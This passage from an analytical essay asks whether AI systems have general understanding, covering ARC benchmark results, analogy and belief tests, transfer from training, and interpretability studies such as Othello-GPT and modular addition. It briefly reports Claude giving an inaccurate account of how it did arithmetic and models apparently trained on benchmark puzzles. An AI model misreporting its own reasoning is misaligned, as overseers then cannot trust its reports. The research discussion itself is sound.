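Christiano's explanation was that evolution had not been selecting for the abilities that changed. Chimpanzees do not survive by doing science or accumulating culture, so natural selection did little to make them good at either. Simple changes might have greatly improved these abilities, but they came only once they were useful to the animals that had them. AI developers, by contrast, look for anything that makes their systems more useful, so Christiano expected AI to improve more smoothly.

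Ngo tested this by asking why other animals had not evolved even a simple language. Parrots can form words, and a little culture would seem useful to many species. He gave roughly equal odds to two explanations. Culture may be of little use without other abilities, in which case the leap doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Or individuals may gain little from sharing what they know, as Christiano's argument suggests. Ngo also doubted that AI developers would spot every simple improvement, since they too can overlook good ideas for years.

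Christiano and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions, since Christiano explained why the change was sudden and Yudkowsky inferred what must have changed. A compact general ability could appear suddenly because nothing had selected for it before. Hanson disagrees with Yudkowsky more directly, and their disagreement matters more here because it is about whether general understanding comes mainly from a mechanism in each brain or from what people put into it.

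### What one case can show

The human case can't settle that disagreement because too many things changed at once. Suppose, for illustration, that people achieve 1,000 times as much as chimpanzees, and that this is the product of three factors, which are better brains, better communication and larger populations. The factors could be 10, 10 and 10, or 50, 2 and 10, or 2, 50 and 10. Yudkowsky emphasises brains and Hanson's view is closer to emphasising communication, but the total is the same in each case. Yudkowsky recognised this problem, and noted that the more we credit to writing, the less we can credit to brains. To separate the factors, we would need other species that had acquired some of them and not others.

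Suddendorf (2008) argues in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* that the gap between human and animal minds looks so sharp because all our closest relatives are extinct. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals could take Herrmann's tests, we might find a series of small steps or one very large one, but we can't tell which by testing only living apes and humans.

The gap between chimpanzees and people also doesn't show that human intelligence is the highest possible. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) treats conceptual understanding as a step from zero to one, which can't happen twice. Yudkowsky thought it safer to say that human intelligence is more generally applicable than a chimpanzee's, since many people try and fail to learn linear algebra.

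Human evolution is strong evidence against a radical difference between minds with general understanding and minds without it. General understanding evolved through changes to a primate brain that left its basic proportions the same. But more practice at what chimpanzees already do would not have produced algebra. That required some combination of more neurons, better algorithms and better ways of learning from others, and we don't know how much each contributed.

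Language models have neither a primate brain nor a childhood, so they are a second case of a system acquiring broad abilities. They are not an independent case, because they learned from human writing. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought that GPT-3, an early model, was less deeply general than a chimpanzee. Later AI systems have proved famous theorems, which no chimpanzee could understand. Hanson could attribute this to the culture the systems absorbed, and Yudkowsky could reply that training had produced a compact general ability after all.

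## How AI systems cope with tasks they were not trained for

When a language model answers a question correctly, its training data may have included a very similar one, so unfamiliar tasks are a better test of general understanding. A system with only a large collection of skills should fail at tasks outside all of them, while a system with general understanding should be able to work out what to do. If general thought has its own mechanism, adding skills to a system without it shouldn't help much with really unfamiliar tasks. If general thought consists only of knowledge, computing power and programs, systems should cope with stranger tasks as they get more of the right ones.

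No task is completely new. A new sudoku differs from earlier ones only in where its numbers go, so someone who knows sudoku needs no new idea to solve it. A game whose rules and aim the player has to discover is much less familiar, but even then it helps to know that objects usually stay where you put them. A high score on a new task therefore means little until we know what the system could carry over from its training.

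### Puzzles with unstated rules

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, which is what he means by intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded to run the tests, describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each of the original 2019 puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a very small invented example, in which R, B, G and Y are red, blue, green and yellow squares:

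| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `R · ·` | `· · ·` | `· G ·` | `· · ·` | `B · R` |
| `· · B` | `· · ·` | `· · ·` | `· · ·` | `· · ·` |
| `· · ·` | `· · ·` | `· G ·` | `· G ·` | `· · G` |
| `· · ·` | `R · B` | `· · ·` | `· G ·` | `· Y ·` |

In the first example, the coloured squares move to the bottom row. In the second, one green square stops a row higher, on top of the other, so the rule can't just be that squares move to the bottom row. A better rule is that squares fall until they hit the floor or another square. The bottom row of the test grid should therefore become blue, yellow and green, with red resting on the green.

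The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they got larger, and improved sharply only in late 2024, when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. For 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten people who tried it succeeded.

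Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with several steps or several interacting parts. People needed about 30 seconds per puzzle in version 1 and a few minutes in version 2. The average person scored 60%, while o3, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, scored about 3%. By December, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). ARC Prize also runs a contest for programs that work offline on modest hardware. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, and the 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The leading models of November 2026 score about 94% to 96%.

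Practice on similar puzzles probably explains a good deal of this progress. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few new puzzles will be very different from those it has already seen. The foundation thinks this happened with leading models, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used 3 for green and 6 for magenta in its reasoning. Those are ARC's colour codes, but nothing in the prompt mentioned ARC or its colours. This is strong evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how many of its answers depended on that training.

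Very limited programs can solve some ARC puzzles without broad understanding. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network for an hour and a half on only ARC puzzles. The training data included the examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles it would be tested on. The network solved 44% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of version 2's. Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need. A larger network of 76 million parameters, still tiny compared with a language model, scored 35.69% on version 2 in the 2026 contest. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that fit the examples. It solved 13.33% of version 2's public puzzles for $0.000035 each. None of these systems could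 follow a simple story, so moderate scores on the first two versions are not evidence of breadth. Scores above 90% are harder to explain without breadth, but it is still unclear how much practice contributed to them.

### Games without instructions

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and knows which controls are available, but has to discover what they do and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

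The designers also tried to keep the games unlike one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. This is the same idea as measuring how much two subjects share by how much one model can compress both.

A player's score depends on how many actions they take to finish each level, compared with the median for people who finished it. *Schema* (2026) describes the penalty for extra actions as quadratic, so a player who takes twice the median gets a quarter of the credit. A system that finished every level but took ten times as many actions as people would score 1%. A very low score could therefore mean either that a system learned nothing or that it learned slowly.

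They did not stay low for long. In May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one test setup and 62.7% in another. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The alternative uses a "provider adapter", software that preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The latest results from ARC Prize and Faisal include:

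| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3, with adapter | Version 3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model worked out each game's rules and invented a shorthand for recording where things were and which moves to make next. With the adapter, at one reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their lead in using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games, but that lead lasted less than six months.

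People were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, whereas the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. The foundation estimated that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

Practice may have helped here too. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which games Astra trained on, and a company can generate practice games as well as puzzles. But each game has its own rules, which a player must learn while playing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does this visibly. It tests a guess about the rules with a few moves, then records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The test games did not change its underlying model, and it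 learned whatever it knew about a particular game by playing.

If training taught these systems how to explore an unfamiliar game, they learned a broad skill, much like the doctor's habit of asking what has changed recently. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models only fill in blanks in ready-made procedures, unless finding out how something works can itself be one of those procedures. It is unclear how far the skill extends beyond games. ARC's games respond the same way every time and have a definite way to win, and the foundation says a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It is developing a fourth version of the benchmark, about inventing new ideas, for early 2027.

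### Ability and performance

The gap between the two setups is an example of an old problem in linguistics and psychology. Researchers distinguish competence, which is what someone can do, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A fluent speaker who is drunk makes grammatical mistakes but has not forgotten the language.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The Decoder attributed this to the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the same model keep its reasoning and summarise what no longer fitted in its memory. With these changes, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup, so its earlier failure was weak evidence about whether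 it could learn the game.

The adapter used for the later result contains no information about the games, so any understanding of them had to come from the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) takes the opposite view and credits the result to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize defends its standard setup as a way to compare companies' models on equal terms. That is a good reason to use it for ranking models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The foundation also tried giving Astra a place to write and run code, and Astra built a small library of programs for some games. Comparing Astra with people under those conditions would not have been fair, because people in the study had no such tools, or even a scratch pad.

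ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public got the same information as the models and one attempt at each game. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Some may have run out of time in the 90-minute session or not cared much about the $5 bonus. Since people failed most of these attempts, a single failure does not prove that someone lacks general intelligence.

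It is harder to give people and models equal practice. Most adults have played some video games, and all have spent decades among solid objects. A model's training is different and far larger, so if a person and a model get the same score, that doesn't show they learn equally well from the same experience.

### Shuffled alphabets and transparent bags

Researchers often test for understanding by slightly changing a familiar problem. Hofstadter devised puzzles of the form "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?" The natural answer is *ijl*. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did as well as people on many such analogies. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that GPT-3 relied on familiarity with the alphabet, so they shuffled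 the order of its letters.

Suppose *g* and *k* swap places, so that the alphabet runs *a b c d e f k h i j g l* and so on. If *abc* changes to *abd*, then *efk* should change to *efh*, because *h* now follows *k*. A solver who falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer *efl*. Lewis and Mitchell also used alphabets of non-letter symbols. People still did well on the altered problems, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

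Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered problems also require keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models of the time were bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to count, it solved the problems about as well as people. GPT-4 could use the code to find that *k* was seventh, but it still had to work out for itself that the last letter should move on by one. The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy. Lewis and Mitchell were still right that its performance was fragile, since people managed without code.

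Those models are now long out of date. The leading models of 2026 can discover the rules of a game that nobody has explained to them, so they could probably handle a shuffled alphabet too. But games are a different test, and a model could be good at them and still slip back into using the ordinary alphabet.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews a similar dispute about tests of whether models understand other people's beliefs. In one test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model is asked what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and in many such cases GPT-3.5 missed that the person could now see the popcorn. This seemed to prove that it had no grasp of belief, but later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the story spelled out what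 a transparent bag lets you see. The errors apparently came at least partly from a failure to work out what the person could see, and not only from trouble with beliefs.

GPT-4 did as well as people on a collection of older belief tests, but those tests were probably in its training data. It scored about ten percentage points below people on a new set that one group wrote from scratch. In another study, it did about as well as a six-year-old on 40 new tests written by an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis. So familiarity with the older tests had made GPT-4 look more capable than it was, but didn't explain all of its success. To check whether a system has an ability, researchers should change irrelevant features of the tests it passes and remove unrelated difficulties from the tests it fails, then see whether the results hold.

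### What training in mathematics and code does elsewhere

Developers can also run an experiment that is nearly impossible with people: train two copies of a system in almost the same way, give only one of them extra practice in some subject, and then test both on other subjects. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues did this with computer code. Compared with training on ordinary text alone, adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50% to about 54%. Coding performance improved about 12-fold. Practice with code therefore helped with other subjects, but much less than it helped with coding.

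Training in mathematics has had more mixed effects on other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Maggie Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason. Most that had improved at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other subjects. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often got worse at other things, while copies that were rewarded for solving problems correctly themselves improved in other subjects too.

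The method of practice therefore mattered as well as the subject. A likely explanation is that imitation pushes a model towards someone else's way of writing about mathematics, whereas reward strengthens things it can already do, such as checking a step before going on. Those habits are useful in other subjects. This would be transfer through shared elements, as Thorndike and Woodworth described it, and wouldn't require a general capacity that mathematics exercises. The result still counts against the idea that a model's skills are independent of one another.

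### Longer tasks and wider ones

The research group METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that the time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

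A model with a 27-hour time horizon in software succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a programmer 27 hours. This is good evidence that it can keep an overview of a single project. In a task of that length, early decisions constrain later ones and something usually goes wrong, so a model that could write each part but not see how the parts fitted together would rarely finish. But a time horizon doesn't measure how many kinds of task a model can do. A chess program that could play for a month without a mistake would be no better at anything else than one that could play for an hour. Nor can we infer from the software horizon how well a model would settle a dispute between neighbours, where no program can check the answer. Even in software, succeeding half the time is well short of reliable competence.

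AI systems that learn unfamiliar games faster than most people can still do an unfamiliar job worse than the people who already do it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's general index of AI ability and score nearly perfectly on ARC's games with an adapter. By the rules that apply to the transparent bag, this failure doesn't show that the models lack some general capacity, since they may only have lacked background that an employee picks up in the first month.

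## Whether capable AI systems hold a connected picture of a subject

Like the two students with full marks in every exam, two AI systems can give the same answers even though one has a single model of the subject and the other has many separate rules. This difference matters if understanding a subject means having a mental model of it.

Researchers have three main ways to test whether an AI system holds a connected picture of a subject. They can train a small program, called a probe, to read information such as the position of pieces on a board from the activity of a network's neurons. They can change that activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Or they can retrain the network on a few examples of a related task and see what carries over. Probing alone is weak evidence, because a network may contain information that it never uses.

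### A board recovered from a list of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. You can't directly read who holds which square from a list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on such lists without showing it a board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz report that it reliably predicted legal moves, even in games that opened with C5, all of which the researchers had left out of its training.

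Li's probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. But those probes were small neural networks themselves, so they could have computed part of the board rather than just reading it from the model. Simpler probes, which only add up the neurons' activity using fixed weights, did badly when trained to tell whether a disc was black. Neel Nanda and colleagues instead trained them to tell whether it belonged to the player about to move, so that a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's. These simple probes could then read the whole board almost perfectly.

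Both groups also edited the model's activity so that it represented a slightly different board, for example with one disc in the other colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal only on the edited board, which is strong evidence that it was using its representation of the board to choose them. It seemed to rely on this representation less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

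Retraining gave a less clear result. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained networks to predict Othello moves and then retrained them on sets of 100 examples, in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that builds on its knowledge of the board should give the same label to any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, a network of the same type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, while one that had never seen Othello before the retraining scored 0.71. When networks retrained to reconstruct the board got it wrong, the board they produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks seem to have mostly kept what they needed to pick legal moves.

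Earlier training on Othello still helped when the networks were retrained to identify which colour had more discs. The network with that training was right 96% of the time, and the one without it 75%. A network can evidently use a representation of the board for one task without being able to use it readily for every other task.

### Several ways to add

Addition illustrates the contrast between one method and many. Some networks memorise their examples and then abruptly begin to solve new ones. One of these was learning modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the method that Nanda and colleagues found inside such a network.

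The network treats numbers as angles and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is 60° after a full turn, or 2 o'clock. To turn the angle back into a number, the network scores every possible answer by how closely its angle matches. If the score is the cosine of the gap between the two angles, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.87, which leaves only a small margin. So the network also uses circles on which the numbers go round faster. If each hour takes up 150° instead of 30°, the neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives a total of 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours, and at most 1 for any other answer.

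Language models have to do much more than add, and their methods are messier. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that estimated the sum at around 92 and another that worked out from the final digits that it must end in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five is enough to identify 95. But when researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens.

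Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3 does arithmetic with a collection of rules that each apply only to a limited range of numbers. But a 2026 study of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, found a group of just 28 neurons that the model used for many kinds of addition. When asked what month comes eight months after June, the model converted June into 6, added 8 to get 14, and converted 14 into February. The researchers had expected it to use a separate 12-position circle for months.

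Queloz and Beckmann point out that a crude rule can be part of a reliable method if other rules make up for what it lacks. Finding a crude rule inside a model is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the task.

### Predicting orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network could get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. It did this extremely well, even for solar systems it had never seen, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.) They then retrained the network to predict the force of gravity on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

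m<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub> ÷ r<sup>2</sup>

where m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them.

The network's predictions of the force were poor. To find out what law they followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m<sub>1</sub>)) and didn't depend on distance. The same procedure did produce Newton's law when applied to a simple program that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, so the test was fair in that respect.

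Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb rather than one law. But orbits can be predicted without knowing the forces involved. Kepler, who could not have stated Newton's law either, predicted them from the shape of the orbit.

The network seems not even to have represented the planets' positions well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this to the way its data was encoded. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 labels, and at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring labels meant neighbouring places. They gave new networks plain coordinates from a simpler simulation with one planet, and added small random errors to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes.

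What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they were given. Probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from a network given the last 100 positions, with an R² of about 0.998. They could read the force even more accurately from a network given only the last two, with an R² of about 0.999. Two positions are enough to show how a planet is moving, and the force determines how that motion will change. The network given 100 positions made better long-range predictions, so there was no reason for it to learn Newton's approach instead.

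Judging by these two networks, it seems a network can form one compact model of a subject rather than a patchwork. That model will suit the network's task, but it may not be the deepest one available. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not edit what they found, so their results are better evidence of what the networks contained than of what the networks used. They also knew to look for forces only because Newton had already discovered them.

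Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the force test on three leading language models of 2025. They gave each model 450 positions along an orbit and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. They did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, although these models could easily have stated Newton's law. Like the students who had read about the fortress, they may have learned the principle but failed to connect it to the problem.

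### Defining a concept and misusing it

GPT-4o explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when researchers asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". When they asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said that they don't.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often models fail to apply concepts they can define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, the models misjudged whether an example fitted about 27.5% of the time, while guessing would have been wrong half the time. (The paper reports this rate as 0.55, because it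 doubles the figure so that guessing counts as 1.) The models also failed 40% of the time at producing an example, and 40% of the time at editing one so that it did or didn't fit.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand things in ways that people don't, they can pass the same exam without the ability it is meant to test.

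When shown their own examples in a separate conversation, the models also contradicted their earlier answers about 11% of the time on average. The figure was 32% for GPT-4o but only 1.5% for o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. These models are now old, and the newest ones may do much better.

Queloz and Beckmann don't think such failures prove that a model has no knowledge behind the definition it gives. The relevant knowledge might be missing, but the model might also have failed to activate it or applied it to a garbled version of the problem, or a cruder rule might have outweighed it. In one study of language models that made mistakes balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms inside the models raised their accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

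A network that had learned to predict the routes of Manhattan taxis sometimes made impossible moves, especially after researchers forced it to take detours. They concluded that it had nothing like a true map of the city. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from its activity. The errors came from the part of the network that tracked the taxi's position on the map.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its internal methods are, from its hold, meaning how reliably those methods control what the model does. This distinction is a good reply to the charge that the understanding is fake, but a weaker defence of the model's overview, because an overview is supposed to connect things. If GPT-4o could not apply its knowledge of rhyme to the poem it was writing, it had separate pieces of that knowledge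 but no connected picture of rhyme.

### Grades of understanding inside a model

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three grades. They call the lowest conceptual understanding, in which a model connects the different ways one thing can appear. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has an internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge that becomes active when the bridge is mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a picture. When researchers fixed the representation's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge.

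At the second level of understanding, a model connects things through facts about the world and may update them when the world changes. Othello-GPT does this with its board. At the highest level, a model grasps a principle that unifies many facts, as the network that performs modular addition does.

A model at the second grade can have something close to a doctor's overview of a patient. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in her upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom to check for, and Claude suggested disturbed vision. They traced its internal activity and found that the suggestion came largely through a representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that they had not mentioned. When they suppressed this representation, Claude suggested loss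 of appetite instead, which would fit a problem with the bile ducts. This is only one case, but a model that merely associated the words in the question with the words in the answer would not have behaved this way.

These grades measure how well a model understands a subject, not how well it connects one subject with another. Llama uses the same 28 neurons for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, which is a modest example of a connection between subjects.

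It is unclear whether larger models share more of their representations between subjects. Yuan and Søgaard found that larger language models of different designs arrived at strikingly similar representations of the Othello board. But two models can resemble each other even if neither shares much between subjects. Han and colleagues' results suggest more specialisation, since later models had more specialised parts than GPT-2. Liu and colleagues found that using more than about eight numbers to represent each position hardly improved how well a network represented space, whereas more data and fewer labels helped a great deal. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough. Most of these studies examined models far smaller than the best ones of 2026.

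### Shallow and deep understanding of language

*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between shallow and deep understanding. Its opening example is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds like a good sentence until you try to work out what it means. The paper argues that the brain's language system, a network of regions in the left hemisphere, represents how words go together but doesn't check the result against what we know of the world. This system responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about someone walking a dog, and severe damage to it can leave a person's general knowledge and reasoning intact. The paper compares it to early language models such as GPT-2, which were fluent but not good for much else.

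On this view, understanding a sentence deeply requires the language system to pass information to other systems that build models of minds, objects and places. The evidence is clearest for minds. A set of brain regions that responds when people think about someone's beliefs also responds strongly when they read a story that depends on beliefs, but not when they read a similar story that depends on physical facts. The evidence for objects and places is only suggestive. Activity in these systems also doesn't prove that someone has understood, since a person may try to picture a situation and fail, and psychologists have no agreed way to measure depth of understanding from behaviour.

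If Casto and colleagues are right, deep understanding in people depends on connections between specialised systems, and a person who is half-listening may make very few of them. This fits the view that understanding is well-organised knowledge, but it again raises the problem of selecting which systems should process a message. Neuroscientists don't yet know whether the language system sends each message to the most suitable system, much as a router does in a mixture of experts, or broadcasts everything, with each system processing only what is relevant to it.

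### Whether people would pass the same tests

Researchers can't read or edit a person's thoughts in as much detail as they can a network's, so the fairest comparisons are of behaviour. Like Claude, people estimate sums and check the last digit. They also often believe they can explain things that they can't, so Claude's false account of its own arithmetic is less different from human behaviour than it seems. People's skills also transfer poorly to new tasks, as Thorndike and Woodworth found when they changed the shape of the rectangles. Most people who solve the four-card puzzle about drinkers fail the version with letters and numbers.

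Queloz and Beckmann accept that the brain does many things in parallel, but they think a person's abilities to explain a task, do it and spot mistakes in it go together closely enough for each to be good evidence of the others. That seems right for rhyme. Someone who can explain ABAB and knows that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft" would probably use them as a rhyme only through carelessness. The claim is less obviously right for game theory, where many students can recite a definition but get the exercise wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would do better, but they support this with examples of mistakes no competent person would make, not with people's scores on the same questions.

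### Whether a patchwork can become one model

Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day. Each day's jurors read the notes that earlier jurors left and add their own. Some reason well and others badly, and none grasps the whole case, but the final verdict may be the one a single expert would have reached. The three specialists who never spoke to each other could not have managed this, because they had no shared notes.

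Adding more rules to a patchwork would not by itself turn it into a single model. For example, a network could add hours on a 12-hour clock without error by storing the answers to all 144 possible sums. To switch to a 24-hour clock, it would have to learn 576 sums, whereas a network that represents hours as angles and adds them would only need to halve the angle for each hour.

A patchwork works as one model to the extent that its parts constrain each other. Claude's estimate and its final digit each rule out answers that the other allows. GPT-4o's definition of ABAB, however, did not constrain its choice of "soft". Researchers can test for such constraints by changing one part of what a system represents and checking whether the rest adjusts. When they changed a disc in Othello-GPT's representation of the board, its moves adjusted too.

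Training can push a network towards or away from a connected model. The network trained on modular addition replaced its memorised sums with a general method, while Othello-GPT seemed to make little use of its internal board once shortcuts worked well enough. Training on many kinds of task might favour connected models, because a shortcut that works for one task will often fail on another, but Queloz and Beckmann expect it to favour many parallel mechanisms. Both could be right, since Llama has separate ways of turning months, weekdays and hours into numbers but adds them all in the same place.

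## Whether human overview improves on specialised judgment

Researchers can't directly observe whether someone has a connected picture of a subject, but they can test for the benefits it should bring. If people see a whole that narrow methods miss, they should be able to explain what they see, and adding their judgment to those methods should improve the results.

### Explaining a zip

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They next wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than they had at the start. Psychologists call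 this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and they have since found it in experts and children too.

People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms by more than they overestimated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. A likely reason is that people test the other kinds of knowledge more often. You find out whether you can cook pasta every time you try, but you can use a zip for decades without having to explain how it works. Claims to see the big picture are also rarely tested, because few people ever have to spell out what they understand.

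The fall in ratings is only a rough measure of what people don't know. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated lowers ratings too, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence. The illusion of understanding may also be growing. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly mistake what they could look up for what they know, and that ready answers from search engines and AI will make this worse.

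Someone who claims to see the big picture can reply that Rozenblit and Keil tested the wrong kind of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that a person who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People who rated their understanding of zips highly may have been thinking of what zips do, which they did know. Someone could similarly understand what things are for and how they fit together without knowing how the parts work.

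### Formulas and clinicians

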